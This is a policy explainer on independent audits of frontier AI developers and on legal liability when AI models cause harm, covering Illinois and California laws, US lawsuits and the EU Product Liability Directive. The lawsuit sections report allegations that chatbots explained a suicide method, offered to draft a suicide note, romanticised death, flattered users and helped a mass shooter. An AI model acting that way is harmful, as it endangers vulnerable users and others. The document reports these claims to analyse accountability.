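- independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the readings, a procedure called a *backcheck*;
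- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot from their chimneys, but the researchers' own measurements found that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the plants' readings varied. The reduction was modest, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants.

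Gujarat's old auditors already had official accreditation, so a licence alone did not keep them honest. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. A legislature that copied only the central payment could get a much weaker result.

The lesson about who chooses and pays should carry over to AI, since auditors in any industry have the same incentive to please clients who might hire them again. Other parts of the experiment carry over less well. An engineer can repeat a chimney reading and compare it with a legal limit. A second AI auditor could similarly confirm whether Ostrow's filter is running for business customers, but two competent teams might honestly disagree about how much the filter reduces the risk of a biological attack. Backchecks would therefore work better for factual claims than for judgements about risk.

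There are also far fewer frontier AI developers than plants. With hundreds of plants to audit, an auditor who angers one has plenty of other work. If six developers shared three qualified auditors, each developer would have a one-in-three chance of drawing the same auditor again the next year. Random assignment would still stop a developer from shopping for a lenient auditor, but the developers and auditors would all know one another.

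The fall in pollution is the Gujarat result least certain to carry over to AI. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that broke the limits, so plant owners had reason to fear an honest report. An honest report on an AI company will change the company's behaviour only if somebody acts on it.

### New York City's missing audits

An audit law can also fail for reasons unrelated to the auditor's independence. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. Each year, they must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity, and post a summary of the results online.

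For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. They found 18 audit reports (fewer than 5 percent of the employers) and 13 notices.

The law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. The 373 employers therefore did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no posted audit may use no such tool, may have decided that a manager's final say takes it outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. The researchers called this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell which of these reasons explains a missing audit.

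Having to publish audit results makes the loophole more tempting, because an employer that decides the law doesn't apply can avoid disclosing bias that an audit might find. The penalties are also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

Illinois avoids part of this problem. Its thresholds for computing power and revenue leave less room for interpretation than "substantially", and outsiders can at least ask why a developer is missing from the state's public list, even if they can't check its computing power. The potential penalties are also much larger. Levi and colleagues note that a developer that fails to have the audit done faces up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

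### What Illinois requires

A company must retain an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins describe the rules in detail.

| Subject | What the Act requires | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result | The developer still chooses the auditor and decides whether to hire it again |
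| Competence | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety | The developer makes the first judgement about who qualifies |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer published | Whether "materials" gives the auditor a right to interview staff |
| Security | The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, require work on its premises and impose confidentiality | How far these limits can go before they obstruct the audit |
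| Publication | Within 30 days of receiving the report, a summary and a redacted copy on the developer's website, with a redacted copy to the emergency-management agency and the attorney general | The developer makes the redactions |
| Retention | The developer keeps the full report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years | When anyone else may read it |

The ban on financial interests is sensible but covers only the most obvious conflict of interest. An auditor that owns no shares in Ostrow can still depend on Ostrow's annual fee. It is also unclear how the rule would treat free computing credits, such as those METR used at OpenAI. They look like an expense if the auditor can spend them only on the audit, but more like payment if it can keep them for other research.

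The audit report, signed by the lead auditor, must describe any material deviation from the Act, explain the reasons for it, and recommend improvements where applicable. It must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real authority. It must also list everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them, and describe the methods used and the information reviewed.

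Those disclosures would improve on common practice. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most existing reports on AI evaluations left out important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. Readers of an Illinois report should be able to see whether its lead auditor used to work for the developer, unless the developer redacts the passage.

### What does "substantially complied" mean?

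The auditor's main finding is whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act. This standard allows for trivial mistakes, such as publishing a revised framework on day 31 instead of day 30. Without some tolerance, every report would probably record a failure and readers would start to ignore the reports.

But the phrase leaves the auditor to decide how serious a failure must be. Suppose Ostrow kept 49 of the 50 promises in its framework but broke its promise to run its biological filter on every product. One auditor might find substantial compliance with one material deviation. Another might conclude that the broken promise was the only one that mattered. Both could defend their findings, and Ostrow would have a reason to hire the more lenient auditor the next year.

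The result also depends on the period the auditor examines. If the filter was off for seven months and Ostrow restored it a week before the auditor arrived, an auditor who looks at present practice could approve the company, while one who looks at the whole year could not. An annual audit ought to cover the whole year, but the phrase itself doesn't make that clear.

The Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Financial auditors can draw on a large body of rules and decades of disputes about what counts as material. AI has no comparable rules, so the first few auditors will largely write their own. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028. This would let a company find and fix its faults early, which benefits everyone. It would also let the company learn how strict a prospective auditor is before the results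 have to be public.

As with any compliance review, a clean report would not show that the developer had promised enough.

### Registers, licences and embedded evaluators

A licensing system could reduce the variation between auditors by setting common standards and removing firms that ignore them. Three states have taken steps towards licensing, all in 2026, but no state yet licenses frontier AI auditors. The proposals often use the term *independent verification organisation*, or IVO, for an outside body that a government approves to assess AI systems.

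| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | Has a state agency convene working groups on standards and procedures for IVOs |
| California AB 1405 | Became law on 9 September 2026 | Creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bans unregistered ones from that date |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in 2026 | Directs a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a bill |
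| California AB 1 | Introduced on 7 December 2026, not law | Would have the state assign evaluators to large frontier developers |

StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that Newsom signed both California laws on 11 September. SB 813 had changed greatly by then. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that an early version would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if they met a private body's standards.

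By July the bill instead proposed a seven-member state commission, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The commission would have written a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced standard for companies that wanted to show they exceeded it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about hospitals, banks, power grids and everything else that uses AI. Under the enacted law, according to the Transparency Coalition, the Government Operations Agency convenes groups of interested parties to write the standards. That addresses the Chamber's point about expertise, although developers will probably have the most staff to send to the meetings.

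AB 1405 requires registered auditors to sign a statement that they followed the law, and it lets anyone report their misconduct to the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not audit a company if they have an interest or relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The agency can investigate them, remove them from the register and refer them to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can qualify for an exemption from some of these rules because the state's accountancy board already regulates them.

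The law also forbids auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft also banned such jobs for 12 months after an audit, and barred auditors from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final summary contains neither waiting period. An auditor could therefore start work at the company days after signing a favourable report, unless the general rule on conflicts of interest or the agency's later regulations prevent it.

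Neither California law requires frontier developers to be audited, though a draft of SB 53 did, so auditors on the state's register are not guaranteed any frontier work. Illinois requires frontier audits but has not created a register of auditors. Its audits start a year before the deadline for California's register, though the register may open earlier because Governor Newsom has ordered state agencies to speed up both California laws.

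Virginia has committed to the least. HB 797 does not license any auditors, and its main result could be a bill for legislators to consider in early 2027.

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, is the only one of the four that would clearly take the choice of auditor away from the developer. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes "state-assigned embedded evaluators", who would work inside large frontier developers. The bill would count a developer as large if it spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, so a start-up with no revenue could qualify. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), the bill would also lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10²⁵ operations.

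The bill follows a state report of 18 November. That report recommended mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, as White notes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, and the text may change substantially before any vote. The bill could also conflict with a federal draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

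Anthropic already has six METR staff working in its offices, but it invited them and can send them away. Under AB 1, the state would assign the evaluators. Evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may come to share their outlook, a familiar problem with bank examiners and nuclear inspectors. Moving evaluators between companies every couple of years would help, though developers would then worry about them taking confidential information to a rival.

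### Four ways to arrange it

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company chooses and pays | Quick to start, and the company can pick people it trusts with secrets | Rewards lenient auditors |
| A regulator assigns the auditor | The company can't shop for a favourable opinion | The regulator must know who is competent, and can play favourites |
| Developers pay into a common pool | No auditor depends on one client's cheque | Does little if the company still chooses |
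| Government staff do the audit | No commercial client at all | Governments struggle to recruit experts, and politicians may interfere |

There are good arguments for letting developers choose their own auditors. A developer has to trust the auditor with its secrets, and it knows which specialists understand its systems. Invited reviewers can also be tough on the company, as METR was on Anthropic. But METR drafted its OpenAI report with future invitations in mind, even though it charged no fee. A commercial firm with salaries to pay would feel more pressure to be invited back.

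The Institute for Law & AI considers the developer's power to select and pay its auditor a key design flaw in current IVO proposals, including the federal FRONTIER Act. It proposes compulsory liability insurance as a remedy. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses its own money, so it has a motive to inspect the company properly. This argument is persuasive for ordinary losses but weaker for catastrophes, where an insurer has few past cases to learn from and could go bankrupt before paying for all the damage.

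A common pool would be cheap by the industry's standards. Brundage and colleagues put the minimum cost of an AAL-2 audit at $1 million, so a pool for six audits would need at least $6 million. At that minimum, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would pay an equal share of $1 million, or 0.2 percent of its revenue. Illinois can already charge large developers a proportional fee, but the money covers the state's costs of running the Act, not the auditors' bills. The Assembly Committee reports that Anthropic supports either government or pooled funding in its policy proposals, along with a possible licensing system.

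Government auditors would not have developers as clients. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed modelling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration. But that agency was short of staff and specialist knowledge, and it let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A government audit office that lacked engineers could end up depending on developers' staff in the same way.

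The Gujarat results support combining the middle two arrangements. A regulator would keep a list of qualified auditors, assign them, and pay them from a pool funded by all large developers. A developer could object to an auditor for a stated reason, such as that the firm also advises a competitor. A small government team could repeat a sample of the checks. That team would need far fewer experts than a full government audit service, and auditors would know that it might catch careless or dishonest findings.

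### Too few auditors

All these arrangements need more qualified auditors than now exist. Business groups opposing an earlier version of AB 1405 called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in saying so, but the law firm Latham & Watkins also expects the Illinois rules to narrow the choice of auditors considerably in the short term. It suggests that companies that already audit cybersecurity could learn enough about frontier models to audit them by 2028.

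A commentary in Fortune (2026) observes that most people with the right knowledge work for the developers. Many future auditors will therefore be former employees, and some will still own shares in the company they left. A strict waiting period would exclude some of the best candidates, but without one, auditors could favour their former employers. A reasonable compromise would be to require them to sell their shares and wait a year or two before auditing their former employer, while leaving them free to audit its competitors. Even this may cause problems, since a former OpenAI engineer might be biased against Anthropic.

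Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators. Standards would help newcomers show that they are competent, but they could also protect established firms from competition if only those firms can afford to meet them.

Four accounting firms audit most of the world's largest listed companies, down from five before Andersen collapsed. In 2005 American prosecutors let KPMG pay $456 million over illegal tax shelters instead of putting the firm on trial, and many observers thought the fear of losing another large auditor influenced the decision. An AI regulator with only two or three approved auditors would find it just as hard to revoke one's approval. Connecticut's new pilot scheme allows the state to approve no more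 than five IVOs, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

Regulators could let more organizations qualify as auditors by approving specialists for part of an audit. A small biosecurity group could test Ostrow's filter while an accounting firm checked who had approved the release, and neither would need enough staff to examine the whole company. The regulator would have to name one of them as lead auditor, because Illinois requires the report to be signed by someone responsible for all of it.

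## Who is liable today when a model causes harm?

Someone harmed through the use of an AI model can sue the company that trained it, the business that built a product on it, or both. California's and Illinois's frontier laws give injured people no new right to sue, so American claimants mostly rely on existing negligence and product liability law. None of the main cases has yet ended in a finding that a developer was liable. The one that got furthest, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, settled in January 2026.

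In the European Union, a revised directive treats software as a product and makes defects easier to prove. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose Ostrow, the invented developer, licenses its model to Calder, an invented health company, which builds a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms. A user tells the chatbot that she has a swollen calf and is short of breath, which can be signs of a blood clot in the lungs. The chatbot suggests a pulled muscle and recommends rest. Two days later she collapses, and the clot leaves her with permanent lung damage.

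A Florida pastor has made a similar claim against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. His case involves no separate deployer because he used OpenAI's own product.

| | What the claimant must show | Why AI makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Negligence** | | |
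| Duty | The company owed her reasonable care | Courts have not settled what a developer owes to people it never dealt with |
| Breach | The company took less care than a reasonable one would | There is no agreed standard for testing a model |
| Causation | The harm probably would not have happened otherwise, and was of a foreseeable kind | The model's answers vary, and a person decides what to do with them |
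| Damage | She suffered a loss the law compensates | Distress or financial loss alone often does not count |
| **Product liability** | | |
| A product | The thing that hurt her is a product | Companies supply models online, much like a service |
| A defect | Its design, manufacture or warnings made it unsafe | Even a good model sometimes gives a bad answer |
| Causation and damage | Much the same as in negligence | The same problems arise |

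Judges sometimes decide breach by comparing costs. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that a company should take a precaution if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Suppose it would cost Calder $100,000 a year to send everyone with these two symptoms to emergency care. If skipping this precaution creates a 20 percent yearly chance of a $2 million injury, the expected loss is $400,000 a year and Calder should have taken the precaution. If the chance is only 2 percent, the expected loss is $40,000 a year and Calder was arguably reasonable to skip it. With a new model, neither side may know which probability is closer to the truth, so Calder's test results would be important evidence.

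The user must also prove that a better answer would have changed the outcome. She must show that she would have gone to hospital and that prompt treatment would probably have prevented the damage, meaning a chance above 50 percent. If doctors put the chance at 40 percent, she would lose under the traditional rule, though some states compensate patients for the lost chance itself. By the time her expert tests the chatbot, Calder may have replaced the model or changed its instructions.

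Under strict product liability, she doesn't have to prove that the company was careless, but she still has to prove a defect. In California, she can show either that the chatbot was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its design caused her injury. In the second case, the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states require the claimant to identify a practical, safer design. An emergency filter would be a good candidate because an expert can test one. It is much harder to prove that Ostrow should have trained the whole model differently.

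### Who Calder's user could sue

Calder is easier to hold liable because it chose the medical use, wrote the chatbot's instructions and knew that people would act on the answers. Calder would point to its warning that the chatbot does not replace a doctor, and argue that she should have sought help when she got worse. A court would have to decide whether a general warning is enough for a product whose purpose is to tell people what their symptoms mean.

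Ostrow would argue that it supplied a general-purpose component and that Calder decided how to use it. American courts often accept this argument from component makers. A supplier is generally liable only if the component was defective, or if the supplier was substantially involved in integrating it into the final product and that integration made the product defective. The user's case against Ostrow would be much stronger if its engineers had helped Calder design the chatbot, or if its staff had known that the model often missed blood clots and still recommended it for medical use.

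She could sue both companies, and each would then have a reason to produce evidence against the other. If both were at fault, a California court could generally make either one pay all her medical bills and lost earnings, but only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering.

Some claimants sue only the developer, even when a user's wrongdoing is more obvious. In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a woman alleges that a chatbot turned photographs of her into sexually explicit images at users' request. She has not sued those users, according to National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026). Anonymous users are hard to find, and many could not pay a large award.

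### If Calder changed the model or Ostrow gave it away

Calder might fine-tune the model by training it further on Calder's own medical notes. If this made the model worse at recognising clots, Ostrow would argue that the defect did not exist when it supplied the model. An expert could test that argument by giving the original and fine-tuned versions the same conversation many times. If only Calder's version suggested rest, Ostrow would have a strong defence. The defence would be weaker if Ostrow sold the fine-tuning service and knew that such training often damaged the model's medical safeguards, because a foreseeable change does not automatically excuse the original supplier.

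If Ostrow had released the weights openly, it might never have heard of Calder. In the United States, strict liability normally applies to businesses that sell or distribute products commercially, so Ostrow would argue that it doesn't cover a free download. The user could reply that Ostrow gave the model away to attract paying customers. To prove negligence, she would have to show that releasing the weights was itself careless, which would be difficult if thousands of other businesses had used them safely.

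However, open weights would help her with the evidence, because her expert could test the same model if Calder had kept a record of its instructions and any changes. These arguments about open models remain largely untested in court.

### How contracts move the cost

Developers commonly use contracts to shift risk towards the deployer. Ostrow might forbid medical use without review by a clinician, disclaim any promise that the model is fit for a particular purpose, and cap its liability to Calder at one year's fees. It might also require Calder to *indemnify* it, which means repaying what Ostrow loses in lawsuits over Calder's product.

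Suppose Calder pays Ostrow $300,000 a year and the user wins $4 million. If she collects from Ostrow, Ostrow can claim the whole $4 million from Calder under the indemnity. If she collects from Calder, the cap limits Calder's claim against Ostrow to $300,000, even if the model was mostly to blame. But the indemnity protects Ostrow only to the extent that Calder can pay. If Calder had only $1 million, Ostrow would bear the remaining $3 million, so it has a reason to require its customers to carry insurance.

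These terms do not bind the injured user, who never agreed to them. Her own agreement with Calder may send disputes to private arbitration. American courts often enforce such clauses, but they are less willing to enforce a complete waiver. In 1963 California's Supreme Court refused to let a hospital make patients give up the right to sue for negligence as a condition of treatment, partly because sick people are in no position to bargain.

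### The American cases so far

The most important rulings so far have come on motions to dismiss, where a judge assumes that the facts the claimant alleges are true and decides whether the law would allow the claim. A claimant who survives such a motion has not yet proved those facts.

| Case | Who sued | Legal theory | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | The mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide | Defective design, failure to warn, negligence | Most claims survived in May 2025; settled in January 2026 |
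| *Raine v. OpenAI* | The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide | Strict liability and negligence, for design and warnings | In a coordinated group of 33 suits; no finding of liability |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | Victims, families and British Columbia | Negligence, aiding and abetting | OpenAI's motions to dismiss are pending |
| Florida's suit | The state's attorney general | Deceptive practices, public nuisance, negligence | No finding of liability |

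Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a role-playing chatbot app, in October 2024. She alleged that its chatbots drew her son, Sewell Setzer, into an intense emotional and sexual relationship before his death. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which she accused of helping to develop the technology. Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. She also let Garcia pursue Google as a component supplier, the theory that Calder's user would need against Ostrow. The case settled before a jury tested the facts or an appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, so other judges are free to disagree.

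Adam Raine began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died in April 2025, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. His parents allege that the chatbot explained a method of suicide and offered to help him write a note, ThePrint reports. They plead both strict liability and negligence in their *First Amended Complaint*, so they could still win on negligence if a court decided that ChatGPT is not a product. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

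In February 2026 a judge coordinated the Raine case with 11 others. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). Coordination prevents contradictory rulings, but it can delay a family whose case is further along. The order also paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over. The group has since grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

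In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he refused because the state cases would not resolve every claim. He did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

#### The school shooting in Canada

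On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI has acknowledged that it banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that she opened another. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that staff had discussed alerting them.

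By September there were 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman (Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). The claimants accuse OpenAI of failing to report a dangerous user and allege that ChatGPT helped her. American law rarely requires anyone to protect strangers from a third person, but it generally requires people to avoid adding to the danger themselves. The allegation that ChatGPT helped therefore matters even if OpenAI had no duty to call the police.

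OpenAI denies that it has a duty like a psychotherapist's to warn others when a patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). California's Supreme Court recognised the therapist's duty in 1976 because of the close relationship between therapist and patient. OpenAI can reasonably reply that it has no such relationship with its hundreds of millions of users. The families suing can answer that OpenAI had already singled out this user and judged her conduct serious enough to ban her. They would also have to prove that a police report in June 2025 would probably have prevented an attack eight months later.

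OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It accuses the claimants of quoting selectively. Those totals are relevant to whether the company took reasonable care, but a few harmful answers could still have contributed to the attack. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the entire chat logs secret but allowed redactions of tactical advice and weapons instructions, so the public should be able to check much of this dispute.

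OpenAI has also asked the court to send the cases to British Columbia, whose laws, witnesses and records they involve (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Within days, the province joined the litigation in California with its own suit against OpenAI, which makes it harder to argue that the California court is intruding on British Columbia's affairs.

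#### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it endangered users and often gave false answers. The alleged harms include suicides, help for mass shooters and the collection of children's data.

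To stop a deceptive advertisement, the state does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, as a bereaved family suing over that death would, but it must show that the advertising was likely to mislead consumers. The state also argues that ChatGPT is a public nuisance, a theory that states have used against opioid companies with mixed results.

Florida also wants Altman to pay personally. An executive is not liable just for running a company that causes harm, so the state alleges Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features to release and disregarded the danger. The state would have to prove this with evidence about his own decisions.

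On 14 October eight more states filed similar suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyses them. Iowa added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents, and California sued in November over the Hugging Face incident. Nine state courts could reach different conclusions about much the same conduct.

### The defences developers use

OpenAI argues in the San Francisco cases that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If the court agrees, the families will have to prove negligence. Older rulings differ on whether published information can be treated as a product. In 1991, a federal appeals court heard a case brought by two readers of a book about wild mushrooms who had eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court refused to treat the book as a product because their complaint was about the information in it. But courts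 have treated inaccurate aeronautical charts as products, since pilots use them much like instruments.

Calder's symptom checker resembles the chart, while a conversation about philosophy is closer to the book. In one of the 33 cases, a Lebanese father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death while discussing Stoicism with his 15-year-old son. Claimants therefore try to focus on features that operate regardless of the subject being discussed. Several families listed ChatGPT's persistent memory, flattery and human-like manner in their request to the Superior Court of California for coordination.

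Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as speech. Conway did not accept this at that early stage but left the question open. The defence has some force, because users have a right to receive information and a company afraid of lawsuits might block useful conversations about suicide or violence. It is less persuasive against claims that a company failed to check users' ages or end a dangerous conversation. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow argues that free speech cannot shield OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

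Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability as the publisher of information someone else provided. It usually prevents a person from suing a social network over another user's post. A chatbot composes its own replies, so the protection is hard to apply to it. A developer could argue more convincingly for protection when its model merely repeats a web page. Appeals courts have given little guidance so far.

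The last common defence is that a person's own decision caused the harm. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as breaking the chain of causation, with exceptions such as when the defendant had a duty to prevent it. In the Raine case, OpenAI blames the boy's "misuse" of ChatGPT and cites terms that forbid its use for self-harm or by teenagers without a parent's consent (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). A developer can make a similar argument when a third person deliberately commits a crime. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

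This defence is weaker when the company could foresee the behaviour. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. After that estimate, the company could hardly call such use unforeseeable. A claimant would still have to prove that ChatGPT contributed to a particular death, and the claim would be harder to win if the user had deliberately bypassed its safeguards.

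### What changes in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, treats software as a product, including AI systems, whether they run on a device or online. Calder would count as the manufacturer of the chatbot and Ostrow as the manufacturer of a component. If the model was defective, the injured user could claim full compensation from either company without proving carelessness. Neither company could use a contract to exclude its liability to her.

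She would still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive gives her help. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
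- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. This would help Calder's user, who cannot explain why a model with billions of parameters overlooked a clot. The companies can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence. Until the EU's postponed rules for high-risk AI systems apply, claimants cannot use a breach of them to establish a presumption of defect.

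A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control takes on the manufacturer's liability for it. Calder could therefore be liable for a model it fine-tuned and resold. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If Ostrow released its model on those terms, the user could not claim from Ostrow under the directive, but she could still claim from Calder, which built the model into a commercial product.

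The directive lets individuals claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not for a purely financial loss. A company may escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. Developers of new models will probably rely on it often.

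Products placed on the market before the cut-off remain under the 1985 directive, but a substantial later update can bring them under the new one. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the rules into national law, and Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. The deadline matters to claimants because a directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. If a country misses it, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a claimant who still loses out may have to seek compensation from the state.

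The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's carelessness caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so in October. A person who loses a job offer because of a biased model therefore can't rely on either directive and must use other laws, such as national negligence rules or laws against discrimination.

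## What would a clearer liability rule look like?

Courts must now decide case by case whether a model is a product, how much care its developer owed and how to divide the blame between developer and deployer. A clearer rule would answer some of those questions in advance. The main American proposals of 2025 and 2026, none of which is law, differ on whether deployers should pay alongside developers and whether an injured person should have to prove that anything was wrong with the model.

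All of them rely on the threat of damages to make developers careful. That threat works fairly well for harms a company can afford to pay for, but badly for catastrophes.

### Why paying for harm changes behaviour

Suppose a model has a 1-in-10 chance each year of causing strangers a $10 billion loss, for an expected loss of $1 billion a year. A filter that costs $200 million a year would halve that chance, preventing $500 million of expected harm a year. If the developer never has to compensate anyone, it loses $200 million a year by using the filter, apart from any effect on its reputation. If it has to pay for the harm, the filter saves it an expected $300 million a year after costs. Liability therefore gives the company its own reason to look for the cheapest precaution, even if no official knows that the filter exists.

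Negligence law can produce the same result, but only if a court can tell that a reasonable company would have installed the filter. Strict liability avoids that question. It also makes a developer pay for harm that occurs despite every sensible precaution, so the developer has to consider whether to release the model at all. The economist Steven Shavell made this point about driving in 1980. A careful driver who pays only for accidents caused by carelessness has no reason to drive less, even though every extra mile adds some danger.

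Opponents argue that strict liability would discourage useful inventions. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI calls this the best argument against strict liability, but replies that the rule only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That reply is incomplete because developers capture only part of the value they create. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations. If a model brings society $10 billion in benefits and $3 billion in harm, society gains $7 billion. But a developer that earns $2 billion from the model and pays for all the harm loses $1 billion, so it would withdraw the model. Governments could make up the difference with grants or tax relief, which would at least avoid making injured people subsidise everyone else.

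### When the harm exceeds the company

A 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 trillion in harm is also an expected loss of $1 billion. But a company worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $50 million, or 5 percent of the total. The $200 million filter would still prevent $500 million of expected harm, but it would save the company only $25 million, so a company that cared only about its finances would not buy it.

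Economists call such a company *judgment-proof* because a court can order it to pay but can't collect. The largest developers are worth many times more than $50 billion, and one worth $500 billion could pay 50 percent of the damages instead of 5 percent. But its stock would probably collapse after a catastrophe, leaving victims to recover far less than the company had been worth the day before. If the disaster were bad enough to stop the courts from working, victims couldn't sue at all.

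Strict liability does not solve the problem of a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes, because it changes when the company must pay without giving it more money to pay with. Shavell argued in 1984 that inability to pay is one of the main reasons to regulate a danger in advance rather than leave it to lawsuits.

### Four proposals compared

| Proposal | Who pays | What the claimant must prove | Who may sue |
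|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill | The developer; also a deployer that substantially modified or deliberately misused the system, or whose developer can't be made to pay | That the developer was careless, broke an express promise about the product or supplied a dangerously defective one, and that this caused the harm | Injured people, alone or as a class; federal and state attorneys general |
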